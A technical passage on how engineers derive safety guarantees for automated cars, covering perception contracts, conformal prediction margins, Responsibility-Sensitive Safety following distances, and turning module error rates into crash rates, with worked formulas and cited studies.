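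For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the definition for ride comfort and treat safety separately. They distinguish a safety-critical miss, an error that makes a dangerous situation look safe, from a safety-critical ghost, which makes a safe situation look dangerous. A ghost can cause a crash if the car brakes hard at speed with another vehicle close behind. They aim for less than one accident from such errors per billion hours and rely on redundant sensing channels to reach that goal.

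### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts to show that a car stays safe over a whole drive, which a bound on decision quality in each image does not establish. The method starts with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect. Engineers find a set of safe states $R$, called an invariant, that the car never leaves under this controller. For a lane-keeping system, $R$ might contain all combinations of position and heading from which the car can stay in its lane.

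The contract $M$ then assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of allowed percepts, meaning values that perception may report in that state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions:

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R \quad \text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } y \in M(x)$$

$$\text{Conformance:}\quad h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } e \in E'$$

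Here $g$ is the controller, $f$ gives the car's next state, $h$ is the real perception system, and $E'$ is a set of conditions such as weather and lighting. Correctness means no allowed percept can make the controller take the car out of $R$. Conformance means $h$ reports only allowed percepts. If both hold and the car starts in $R$, it stays there by induction.

The allowed error depends on the state. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one near the edge and pointing outwards. As with the taxiing aircraft, software can prove the part about the controller and the vehicle's motion (correctness), but nobody can prove the part about the network (conformance). *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach. It built the largest sets of percepts that kept the car safe, then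 measured how often the real network's output fell inside them. The match exceeded 90% in some conditions but was poor in parts of the state space.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, tested whether software can learn such contracts from data. They simulated a small electric car that estimates its heading and its distance from the lane centre using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. They generated 24,144 images at positions and headings spread evenly over the permitted range, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the range into 40 regions. The invariant allowed a combined measure of distance and heading error to grow only while it stayed below a small limit.

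All of the network's estimates preserved the invariant in 30 of the 40 regions, but some broke it in the other ten. For each region, a learning algorithm proposed a decision tree as the contract. A solver then searched for an estimate that the tree allowed but that broke the invariant, and the algorithm revised the tree until the solver found none. At speeds of 2.5 to 3 metres per second (about 10 km/h), the best version found a contract for all 40 regions. In some cases the solver's numerical limits left the proof incomplete, and the team accepted the contract anyway.

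They then ran 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, which gave at least 320,000 new estimates. The contracts correctly sorted 99.9% of the estimates in the safe regions into harmless and harmful. In the unsafe regions the figure was 80% or 89%, depending on the form of the contract.

These figures measure the contracts, not LaneNet's accuracy. When the car was at the edge of the road and pointing away from the centre, the network often failed and the controller steered off the road. A contract can identify such an estimate as harmful, but cannot make the network produce a better one. It can also reveal an error that happens to do no damage. On one three-lane road, the network detected only two lanes, so the car kept its heading when it should have steered right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but would have at higher speeds. The contract must hold for all speeds in the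 invariant, so it classed the estimate as unsafe.

The amount of data also limits the evidence of conformance. If engineers test 24,144 fresh, independent images and find no violation, the 3/p rule puts the violation rate below about one in 8,000 images. At 20 images a second, that still allows a violation about every seven minutes. Each violation breaks the induction, though few will cause a crash.

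### Correcting perception during the drive

The contract starts from the true state, which a car on the road does not know. Miao and colleagues therefore turn it around. For each reported percept $y$, they calculate the set of true states that could have produced it:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of these states. If perception reports a vehicle 40 metres ahead in fog and the true distance could be anything from 25 to 45 metres, the controller assumes 25. This keeps the car safe if the real network conforms to the contract and if any action safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others.

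Miao and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate the set of possible states, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and percepts from three hours of simulated driving. They tested it on a car following another vehicle in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only nine were safe with real perception, all under clear skies. In the other 45, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the time the car needed.

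In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the estimated set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction is a large practical improvement over a system that failed in every scenario with fog or rain, but 91.2% is far below the 100% that the proof requires.

Missed objects are particularly hard for this method to handle. If perception can report an empty road when a pedestrian is standing on it, the true states consistent with that report include one with a pedestrian directly ahead. A controller that always planned for the worst of these states would have to stop whenever perception reported an empty road. The designer must either exclude such misses from the contract and show separately that they are rare enough, or limit the distances at which they can occur and how long they can last.

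### Margins with a chosen failure rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to draw regions containing the true value with a chosen probability. It needs no model of how the network works. Suppose engineers have measured the position error for 99 objects and sort the errors by size. If the next object comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the enlarged list. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th of the original errors is therefore at least 95%, so a margin of that size will contain the true position 95% of the time. In general, with $n$ past errors and an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$, the margin is the error at place

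$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no finite margin is enough.

Many applications of conformal prediction to object detection put a margin around each detected box. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes margins that cover all the edges of a box at once, and versions that add a set of possible classes, such as pedestrian or cyclist. These margins don't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that guarantees about detected objects don't cover such misses.

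Misses count if the method also sets the detector's confidence threshold, the score below which it discards a possible object. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, first set this threshold, and then the size of the margins and the sets of classes. In the version that Taylor and colleagues use for the threshold, $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per image at threshold $\tau$ in $n$ test images. The engineer chooses the highest threshold for which

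$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable share of misses. The added 1 stands for an imaginary next image in which the detector misses everything. With 100 images and an $\alpha$ of 20%, the measured share must be no more than 19.2%. Lowering the threshold finds more real objects, but it also lets through more ghosts, which this guarantee does not limit.

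Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, extended conformal margins to a whole run of a robot. They simulated 400 rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs, and ran an existing detector from 2,000 positions in the space. For each room, they found the smallest margin they had to add to the detector's boxes to cover every visible chair from every position. To limit failures to 15% of rooms, they needed a margin of 0.75 metres on each side of a box. A version that averaged over positions needed only 0.05 metres.

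Dixit and colleagues tested the larger margin on a real four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. The robot was safe in 90% of them, compared with a guarantee of 85%. With the averaged margin, perception classed occupied space as free in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, since a true safety rate as low as 76% could plausibly produce the same result, but the difference between the two methods is clear.

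A margin of 0.75 metres would take up too much space on many streets. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so enlarging a parked van at the edge of the lane by that margin would leave the car 5 centimetres. The robot avoided most of this loss of space by combining views. Since the guarantee holds from all positions at once, any space that one view shows to be free must be free, and the enlarged obstacles shrink as the robot moves. This reasoning requires obstacles that stand still, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, but a pedestrian can walk into a space that was free a second ago.

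This method counts complete misses, because a chair without a box stays uncovered unless the margin of a neighbouring box reaches it. If the detector missed a chair completely in more than about 15% of rooms, the required margin would become huge or infinite. Taylor and colleagues report such a case from a study of railway signals, where two of three detectors could not meet the target because some images had no detections at all. The guarantee does not cover chairs hidden behind other objects, so the planner has to treat space the robot cannot see as possibly occupied.

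### What "99%" refers to

A 99% guarantee can mean very different things, depending on what counts as one random draw. The table is for a hypothetical car that processes ten images a second, passes 200 pedestrians an hour and drives for one hour at a time.

| One random draw | Example | What a 99% guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| An image | Probably approximately correct sensing | 360 bad images an hour |
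| A detected object | A margin around each box | Two pedestrians an hour outside their margins, plus any who were never detected |
| A drive | A bound on the chance of leaving the safe states | One bad drive in 100 |
| An environment | The margin for the robot's rooms | One bad place in 100, possibly on every visit |

The 360 bad images could be harmless if they were scattered through the hour, but if they were consecutive, they would amount to 36 seconds without usable perception. A guarantee about environments avoids that ambiguity because it counts a room as a failure if perception fails from any position in it. But a fleet that drives the same streets every day could still fail at the same corner every day. A perception contract covers every state in $R$ and every condition in $E'$, so its definition involves no random draw. Engineers reintroduce randomness when they test conformance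 on a sample of images.

Stricter guarantees need more data, whichever unit they use. By the formula for $k$, the lowest failure rate that $n$ examples can support with a finite margin is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.25% for the 400 rooms. A failure rate of one drive in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded drives, so conformal prediction does not avoid the large distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

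### When the weather or the planner changes

All of these statistical guarantees assume that the next case resembles the recorded ones. Taylor and colleagues set the confidence threshold of a standard detector, YOLOv8x, on images from clear days so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, with the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36%. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the misses back to 20%, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a planner to use. The detector was trained on general photographs, so one trained for night driving would probably do better, but the guarantee does not limit the number of false alarms in either case.

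Separate thresholds also require the car to detect which conditions it is in. The camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog. Even when the weather label is correct, conditions can vary within it, such as between light and heavy rain.

Perception contracts depend on the conditions in $E'$ in the same way. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for conditions in which a contract may fail. For an aircraft landing by camera, it identified a low sun as such a condition. Engineers can then exclude those conditions from the operational design domain or improve the network. The search covers only the conditions that engineers thought to vary.

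*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that weakens gradually when conditions change. The model gives each perception error a range of probabilities, and software calculates the worst-case chance of an unsafe run within those ranges. In a new environment, engineers collect data and estimate the probability that the error rates there still lie within the ranges. They might find a 90% probability that the model still applies, in which case at least 99% of runs would be safe. So far, Peper and colleagues have tried this on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated toy car climbing a hill. On a road, the method would require labelled data from each new environment before the car could rely on the guarantee there.

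Driving is a closed loop, so a new planner can cause a distribution shift even on the same street in the same weather. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build their test data from recordings of human drivers. They argue that any reasonable way of driving changes the sensor data only slightly, and that simple alterations to the recordings can make up for the difference. Testing with the car's own driving would be more accurate, but would require new drives after each major change.

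The robot experiments suggest that the effect is not always minor. When Dixit and colleagues changed one weight in the planner, the share of runs with misjudged occupied space rose from 54% to 64% for the version with averaged margins. It rose from zero to 2% for the version that covered every position, well within its limit of 15%. Cars have less freedom than a robot among chairs, since lanes keep them close to where human drivers go. But an automated car may stop closer to a crossing or creep further into a junction than the recorded drivers did, and small differences in viewpoint there determine whether a pedestrian is visible.

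Checking every position is practical in a room with a few motionless chairs, but not on a street, where the situation includes the position of every other road user and a list of 2,000 cases would cover only a small part of the possibilities. Astorga and colleagues used a more workable approach for lane keeping. They sampled positions and headings evenly, including ones that a good driver would seldom reach, and then tested the contracts on drives in which the network's own errors affected where the car went. If the planner changes, its developers can reuse the images from the even sampling for any states that remain in the invariant, but they have to prove correctness again for the new planner and repeat the test drives.

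## Getting guarantees for prediction and planning

Even if the car detects every object perfectly, any guarantee about its path depends on assumptions about what other road users will do next. Engineers make these assumptions in two main ways. They can set limits by rule, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front, and plan for the worst case within those limits. The resulting guarantee involves no probability, but it holds only while everyone keeps to the limits. Engineers can also learn forecasts from recorded traffic and surround each forecast with a region that usually contains the true position. This gives a probabilistic guarantee, which is valid as long as traffic behaves as it did in the recordings.

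### Deriving a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with two cars in one lane and ask how much distance the rear car needs so that it cannot hit the front one.

In the worst case, the front car, travelling at $v_f$, brakes at the assumed maximum rate $b_f$ and stops after $v_f^2/(2b_f)$. The rear car, travelling at $v_r$, needs a response time $\rho$ before it brakes and may still be accelerating at a rate of up to $a$. In that time it covers $v_r\rho + a\rho^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. Because $b_r$ is lower than $b_f$, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The rear car therefore needs a gap of

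$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and is sure to brake at 4 or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8. The safe distance is then 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. Most of this comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car were also sure to brake at 8 or more, the safe distance would be about 19 metres.

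When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $b_r$ or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents a collision is an induction over time, like the one that joined perception and planning contracts. The car starts in a safe situation, and whenever the gap becomes too small, the response restores a safe gap or stops the car before it can hit anything.

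On a road with many cars, the planner calculates a separate limit on its own car's acceleration for each of the others and obeys the strictest. This works because the basic rules never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a rule requiring the front car to accelerate when another approaches fast from behind would break this method, because the front car might also have to brake for the vehicle ahead.

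### What the proof inherits from perception

The proof assumes that the planner knows both cars' speeds. If perception measures the front car's speed as 33 metres per second instead of 30, the formula gives a following distance of about 67 metres. A car at that distance obeys the rule according to its planner, but in the worst case it would hit the stopped front car at nearly 10 metres per second (35 km/h). The proof is still correct, but it does not apply here because its assumption about perception is false.

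A planner can allow for such errors if perception guarantees a limit on them. With a possible error of 3 metres per second either way, it should treat a reading of 30 as 27, which raises the distance to 90 metres. This is the same precaution as in the perception contracts. Other inputs matter as much as the front car's speed:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
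| Response time of 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s | 84 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 90 m |
| Rear car sure to brake at 5.6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 45 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 135 m |

### Whether the limits are reasonable

At 30 metres per second, 79 metres is a gap of 2.6 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that human drivers on highways commonly keep much less than 45 metres. Other drivers will probably move into a 79-metre gap, and the car then has to slow down to open it again. Assuming tighter limits on what others may do makes the car more useful in traffic, but it also makes it more likely that somebody exceeds them. Calculation can't settle this trade-off, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these limits.

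Even with good values, the guarantee is only that the car will not cause a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot ensure that none of them hits it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions, but a vehicle-level target usually counts crashes regardless of who caused them. To use the rules in an argument about such a target, a developer also has to know how often other people break the limits.

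For pedestrians, the rules use lower speeds and accelerations. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a person standing in a residential street can move 50 centimetres before stopping, so cars must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around them. On a fast road with a pavement, the car may assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement.

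The assumption about hidden people is harder to accept. Planning for every possible speed of a hidden road user would make many ordinary manoeuvres impossible, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly cut in front of it. In the example with the parked van, the pedestrian does exactly that. The child in Santa Monica ran out from between two cars, and a planner that relied on this assumption could have followed the rules and still hit her. The limits can vary by place, so a developer could assume faster pedestrians near a school at drop-off time. But somebody has to put that information into the map, and checking the proof would not reveal that it was missing.

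Hawasly and colleagues regard the rules as weak requirements derived from vehicle physics and basic limits on visibility, and want requirements that express more of what drivers are expected to do. For example, the UK Highway Code requires a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. How soon the driver can do this, and how close counts as cutting in, depend on the traffic. They have also developed a method that infers hidden road users from the behaviour of visible ones. If a car slows down for no apparent reason, the method assigns a higher probability to something being in front of that car. This reduced collisions in simulation, but it cannot help when no visible road user has seen the hidden one.

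### Putting regions around forecasts

Conformal prediction, used earlier for margins around detected objects, can also provide margins around forecasts. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Record many encounters with pedestrians. Use some of the recordings to train a forecasting network and keep the rest for calibration.
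2. On each calibration recording, measure the distance between the forecast and the true position, separately for each moment at which the network makes a forecast and each moment it forecasts.
3. From these errors, calculate the conformal margin $C$ for that pair of moments.
4. While driving, search for a path that stays at least the safety distance plus $C$ away from every forecast position. Drive the first step of it, then forecast and plan again.

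The margins have to hold for a whole encounter. If an encounter has $T$ steps and the acceptable failure probability is $\delta$, Lindemann and colleagues allow each step to fail with probability $\delta/T$. By the union bound, the probability of a failure at any step is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, so the total stays within $\delta$ even if the errors are linked. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps therefore requires 99.75% at each step. By the formula for $k$ in the previous section, a finite margin at that level requires at least 399 calibration recordings. With exactly 399, the margin is the largest error in the data, so one pedestrian who moves unusually can determine it.

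Lindemann and colleagues first tested this on three simulated pedestrians, forecasting 20 steps over 2.5 seconds and using 2,000 recordings for calibration. In 498 of 500 test recordings (99.6%), every forecast made at the start was within its margin. This is well above the guaranteed 95% because the union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two failures occur in the same recording.

They then simulated a car crossing a junction with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. The next-step margins held 99.985% of the time, compared with a guarantee of 99.83%. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the team calculated the margins for 30 because they lacked data. Over 60 steps, the union bound guarantees only 90%. They also let the planner relax the safety constraint when it found no path that satisfied it. The result is encouraging, but the test did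 not meet the theorem's exact conditions.

Measuring error differently would avoid the union bound. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments*, a later paper from a group that includes Lindemann, uses only the largest error over the whole encounter. A 95% guarantee then needs only 19 recordings. But the same margin applies at every step, so the car keeps as far from a person's predicted position a tenth of a second ahead as from their predicted position several seconds ahead.

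These failure rates are far too high for a road vehicle. A 5% allowance for every 2.5 seconds comes to 72 failures in an hour of continuous driving among pedestrians. Most would be harmless, since a failure only means that a pedestrian left a predicted region, and the car may not be nearby. But a vehicle-level target for deaths is far stricter. Limiting failures to one in a million 20-step encounters would require about 20 million calibration recordings under the union bound, all from the conditions in which the car will drive.

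### When no path satisfies the margins

Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee also requires the planner to find a path at every step. Their proof uses only the margin for the next step, so the planner must find another valid path once the car reaches that step. If the regions around several pedestrians cover the width of the street, no such path exists. Raising the guaranteed probability enlarges the regions, which makes this more likely. Roboticists call it the freezing robot problem when the car stops because it has no valid path, and stopping in the middle of a junction is unsafe.

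Later work has tried to remove this condition. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) updates the regions during the run. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a safe fallback controller, which is also meant to cover situations unlike the training data. Computing time can cause the same trouble. In one of the planners that Hawasly and colleagues describe, a neural network suggests a path and an optimisation program corrects it. They acknowledge that the program may not finish within its time limit. If it doesn't, the path may break some of the requirements.

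### Forecasts calibrated on true tracks

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the planner knows where every pedestrian is and has been. Their margins therefore cover only the forecaster's errors. In a car, the forecaster receives tracks from perception that contain errors in position and speed. If perception misjudges a pedestrian's speed by 0.3 metres per second, a forecast 2.5 seconds ahead can be wrong by a further 0.75 metres, which the margin does not include.

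The most direct fix is to calibrate perception and prediction together. Engineers run the perception software on recorded sensor data, pass its tracks to the forecaster and compare the forecasts with where people went. The resulting margin covers both kinds of error, provided that the true positions were recorded accurately. But every change to the perception software requires recalibrating the forecasts, which loses some of the advantage of making a separate safety argument for each component. Missed pedestrians again count as infinite errors, so for a guarantee of 99.75% per step, no finite margin exists once perception misses somebody in more than about one in 400 calibration cases.

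Engineers can instead keep the two calibrations separate and add the margins. If perception guarantees an error of at most $e$, and an input error of $e$ changes the forecast by at most $Le$, a margin of $C + Le$ is enough. The two guarantees must share the allowed failure probability. Finding $L$ is difficult, and no useful value exists for a forecaster like Uber's, whose output could jump whenever an object's class changed.

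Software can check such properties for simpler forecasters. Hawasly and colleagues describe GRIT, which infers where other vehicles are heading with decision trees learned from recorded traffic. In four urban scenarios it was about as accurate as deep learning methods, and the trees are simple enough for a solver to prove statements about them. An engineer could use such proofs to rule out sudden changes in the output, but not to show that drivers will go where the tree predicts.

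Hawasly and colleagues also recommend testing prediction and planning in simulation with a perception error model, which statistically imitates the mistakes of the real perception software. This takes much less computation than simulating cameras and lidar in detail, and is more realistic than giving the planner perfect positions. However, it produces test results rather than a guarantee, and those results can only be as good as the error model.

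### When people react to the plan

The guarantee can also break because people react to the car. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's behaviour doesn't change how pedestrians move, which they consider approximately true if the car drives cautiously. Suppose engineers record encounters with an old planner and use the prediction errors to calculate a margin of one metre. A new planner that uses this margin passes people at a greater distance or a lower speed. Some people who used to wait now cross, and the old errors no longer describe how far predictions of their movement are off. The engineers could calculate a new margin from new recordings, but using it would change the driving again. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift because the system causes it.

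*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a forecaster that ignores this reaction. The car had to stay at least 0.8 units from the pedestrian, and the region around the forecast was supposed to contain her whole path in 90% of runs. With a margin of about 0.54, calibrated only once, the region contained her whole path in almost no runs. Because the pedestrian steps away from the car, leaving the region does not mean that the car hits her, but the planner could no longer rely on the guarantee.

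Their repair changes the planner in small steps. The developer starts with a margin $r$ that is large enough to be safe, runs the planner many times and calculates the margin $q$ that these runs would have needed. The next margin $r'$ must cover $q$ and also any change in people's behaviour that the new margin will provoke:

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$$

Here $\kappa$ is the product of two sensitivities: how much the plan changes with the margin, and how much other people's movements change with the plan. If $q$ is smaller than $r$, the smallest solution is

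$$r' = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}$$

A second simulation had a quadcopter flying among five others. The starting margin was 8 metres, $q$ was 1.31 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.8 metres, and after five updates it was about one metre. In the simulation with the pedestrian, the margin settled at about 0.78 and her path stayed in the region as often as promised throughout. Recalibrating without the extra term gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, although coverage recovered later.

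This is the most complete fix so far, but it takes many runs. The simulation with the pedestrian needed 1,000 for every update of the planner, to support a guarantee of only 90%. By the same formula, 99% would take at least 15,000. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026), which adapts the approach to teams of cooperating robots, uses a sharper formula that reduces this to 299, in line with the 3/p rule. Both formulas require new runs with the current planner. Running them in simulation is cheaper than on the road, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator shown to be realistic for one planner may not be realistic for the next, because the new planner may behave oddly and confuse real drivers.

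The method assumes that a small change in the plan causes a limited change in people's movements, and the developer also needs a value for that limit. Many reactions on the road are choices between two options. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car at 30 km/h but cross in front of one at 28 km/h, so this small change in speed can shift her position two seconds later by a few metres. A limit that covers such cases makes $\kappa$ very large. The update rule requires $\kappa$ below 1, and the proof that the margins settle requires it below one third. The quadcopter simulation did not meet the second condition, though its margins settled anyway.

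Other repairs have fewer requirements but give weaker guarantees. Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly until the margin stops changing. In simulations with two or three vehicles, this raised the success rate by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. Their guarantee applies only after the process has converged, and they prove convergence only for weak reactions. Cherenson and Panagou list two further approaches. One gives more weight to recordings that resemble what would happen under the new planner, which requires estimating how likely each recording would be under that planner. The other adjusts the margin while driving but controls only the long-run average of failures, so a car could still be wrong at busy crossings if it was right often enough on empty streets.

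Rule-based limits avoid most of these problems. The safe following distance stays safe however the driver in front reacts, as long as that driver brakes no harder than the assumed limit, but it leaves a larger gap in ordinary traffic. A planner can use forecasts to drive smoothly and rules to limit how far it relies on them.

### Combining manoeuvres into a journey

The guarantees so far each cover one situation, such as following a car or passing a few pedestrians. A car could handle every situation on a journey safely and still fail when moving from one to the next. For example, it might leave a junction too fast to stop for a queue just beyond it. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, prove that, under certain conditions, safe driving in each type of situation implies safe driving overall.

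They distinguish three types. In a road configuration, the car has no junction in view and follows whatever is ahead. In a merging configuration, its route joins one with priority, and in a crossing configuration it passes through a junction. For the last two, the car first approaches in such a way that it can still stop, and goes ahead only when a clearance condition holds. At a yield sign, the condition is

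$$V_a\,t + B(V_a) \le d_a$$

where $t$ is the time the car needs to clear the conflict area, $V_a$ is the speed limit on the priority road, $d_a$ is the distance of the nearest approaching vehicle from the conflict point, and $B(V_a)$ is the distance that vehicle needs to stop.

If the car needs 6 seconds to clear the area, the speed limit is 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and other vehicles brake at 4 metres per second squared, the road must be clear for $120 + 50 = 170$ metres. This is the distance a vehicle travels in 6 seconds plus its braking distance. If the car can see only 100 metres, it has to assume that a vehicle is just out of sight, travelling at the speed limit. It would then wait forever unless it could clear the area in 2.5 seconds.

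The proof gives each vehicle a free space, a stretch of its route that ends at the next obstacle or earlier. In a safe state, every vehicle can stop within its free space and no two free spaces overlap, so no vehicles collide. Bozga and Sifakis show that one step of driving from a safe state leads to another safe state, even if the type of configuration changes during the step. By induction, vehicles that start in a safe state remain in one, regardless of their number or routes.

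They list four conditions. Stretches of ordinary road must separate merges and junctions, so that the car never has two in view at once. The car's view along its route and the side roads must not shrink as it drives, and it must be able to see all of a junction from the entrance. Speed limits must not rise on the way to a junction. Finally, the computer must update often enough, which means at least every 200 milliseconds if the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h and the car brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared.

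A developer can use a map to check the first and third conditions and exclude streets that violate them from the operational design domain, which could rule out many streets in a dense city. The second condition is harder to ensure, because a bus pulling up alongside or a patch of fog can shorten the car's view at any time.

The theorem also assumes that perception works and that every vehicle follows the same policies, which rules out ordinary human drivers. The model contains vehicles and traffic signals but no pedestrians or cyclists. Bozga and Sifakis give a policy for changing lanes, but the safety conditions in their proof cover only yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops. They had not yet tested the method in simulation.

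The developer would also have to show that the three types cover everything the car will meet. Bozga and Sifakis leave U-turns and parking to future work. Their model also has no type for more unusual cases, such as a school bus that acts as a signal when it stops and switches on its red lights.

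## Turning module error rates into a crash rate

A perception team may report how many objects per thousand its system misses, while a prediction team may report the share of encounters in which a pedestrian left the predicted region. To convert these figures into crashes per hour or per kilometre, engineers have to estimate how often an error occurs at a moment when it causes a crash.

### Multiplying two rates

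Vaicenavicius and colleagues work through the simplest case, using the car from their earlier example, which brakes for stationary objects. The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. Suppose that road statistics show fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, and that tests show perception failing to report an object in time in fewer than one case in 1,000. Then

$$E[\text{collisions per km}] < 0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5}$$

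This multiplication doesn't require independence, because 0.001 is the conditional probability of a miss given that there is an object. But the test objects must resemble those on the road, since a miss rate measured with cardboard boxes in daylight is weak evidence of the miss rate for black tyres at night.

Both limits come from finite data, so either could be wrong. If the method for estimating the number of objects gives a wrong limit with probability $\alpha_1$, and the method for estimating misses does so with probability $\alpha_2$, the chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ by the union bound. The collision rate is therefore below the target with a confidence of at least $1-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, which is 90% if each limit has a confidence of 95%. If the two data sets are independent, the combined confidence rises only to 90.25%.

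An argument with 20 such estimates needs 99.5% confidence in each to reach 90% overall. According to Vaicenavicius and colleagues, showing that a miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 19,400 tests at 95% confidence and 35,900, less than twice as many, at 99.5%, if the true rate is half the limit.

Confidence in a bound on the failure probability is separate from the failure probability itself. A team can be 99.9% confident that its system misses fewer than one object in 100, and the system may still miss almost that many.

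### Five chances to see the same object

Suppose the car in this example gets five images of an object while there is still time to brake, and perception fails in each with probability 0.1. The car hits the object only if all five fail. Failures in successive images are not independent, but if they were, the probability of a collision would be $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$. In the worst case, the failures always occur together and the probability is 0.1. With 0.01 objects per kilometre, the car would have one collision in 10 million km if the failures were independent, and one in 1,000 km in the worst case.

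Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore use the smallest failure probability of any single image:

$$P(\text{all images fail}) \le \min_j P(\text{image } j \text{ fails})$$

This bound holds even if misses in different images are dependent, because an object that perception misses in every image is also missed in the image where perception is least likely to fail. If the failure probability falls from 0.1 in the first image to 0.001 in the last, the bound is 0.001. Engineers can't test all five positions and report the lowest result, since the lowest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too low. They can choose a position in advance, or use the average over all positions, which is never below the minimum.

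Errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, so treating them as independent is optimistic. A system that misses its target even on that assumption is unsafe. With five failure probabilities of 0.1, the collision rate could be anywhere between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ per kilometre. The target of $10^{-5}$ is within that range, so these figures neither prove nor disprove that the car is safe.

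A small group of difficult objects can invalidate the independent calculation. Suppose the network never recognises one object in 100, and its failures on the others are independent. If the overall failure rate per image is still 0.1, the probability that all five images fail is about 0.01, almost entirely because of the difficult objects. Taking more images of each object would not reduce this probability below 0.01. Engineers do not need to estimate the dependence between images if they record only whether perception reported each object in time during the whole approach. The result already includes any dependence, but each object provides one data point instead of five.

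Once the failure probability applies to a whole encounter, the conversion to hours is simple:

$$\text{crashes per hour} = \text{encounters per hour} \times P(\text{crash per encounter})$$

Multiplying a rate per kilometre by the speed gives a rate per hour, so $10^{-5}$ collisions per kilometre at 50 km/h is one collision in 2,000 hours. Rates per image are harder to convert because bad images may come in runs. The earlier figure of one failure in 28 hours, for one bad image in a million at ten images a second, holds only if bad images come singly. If they come in runs of 18, the car has a 1.8-second lapse about once in 500 hours.

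### From perception errors to highway crashes

Real traffic involves many kinds of errors and situations. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye proposed a general formula for combining them. MTBF is the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision.

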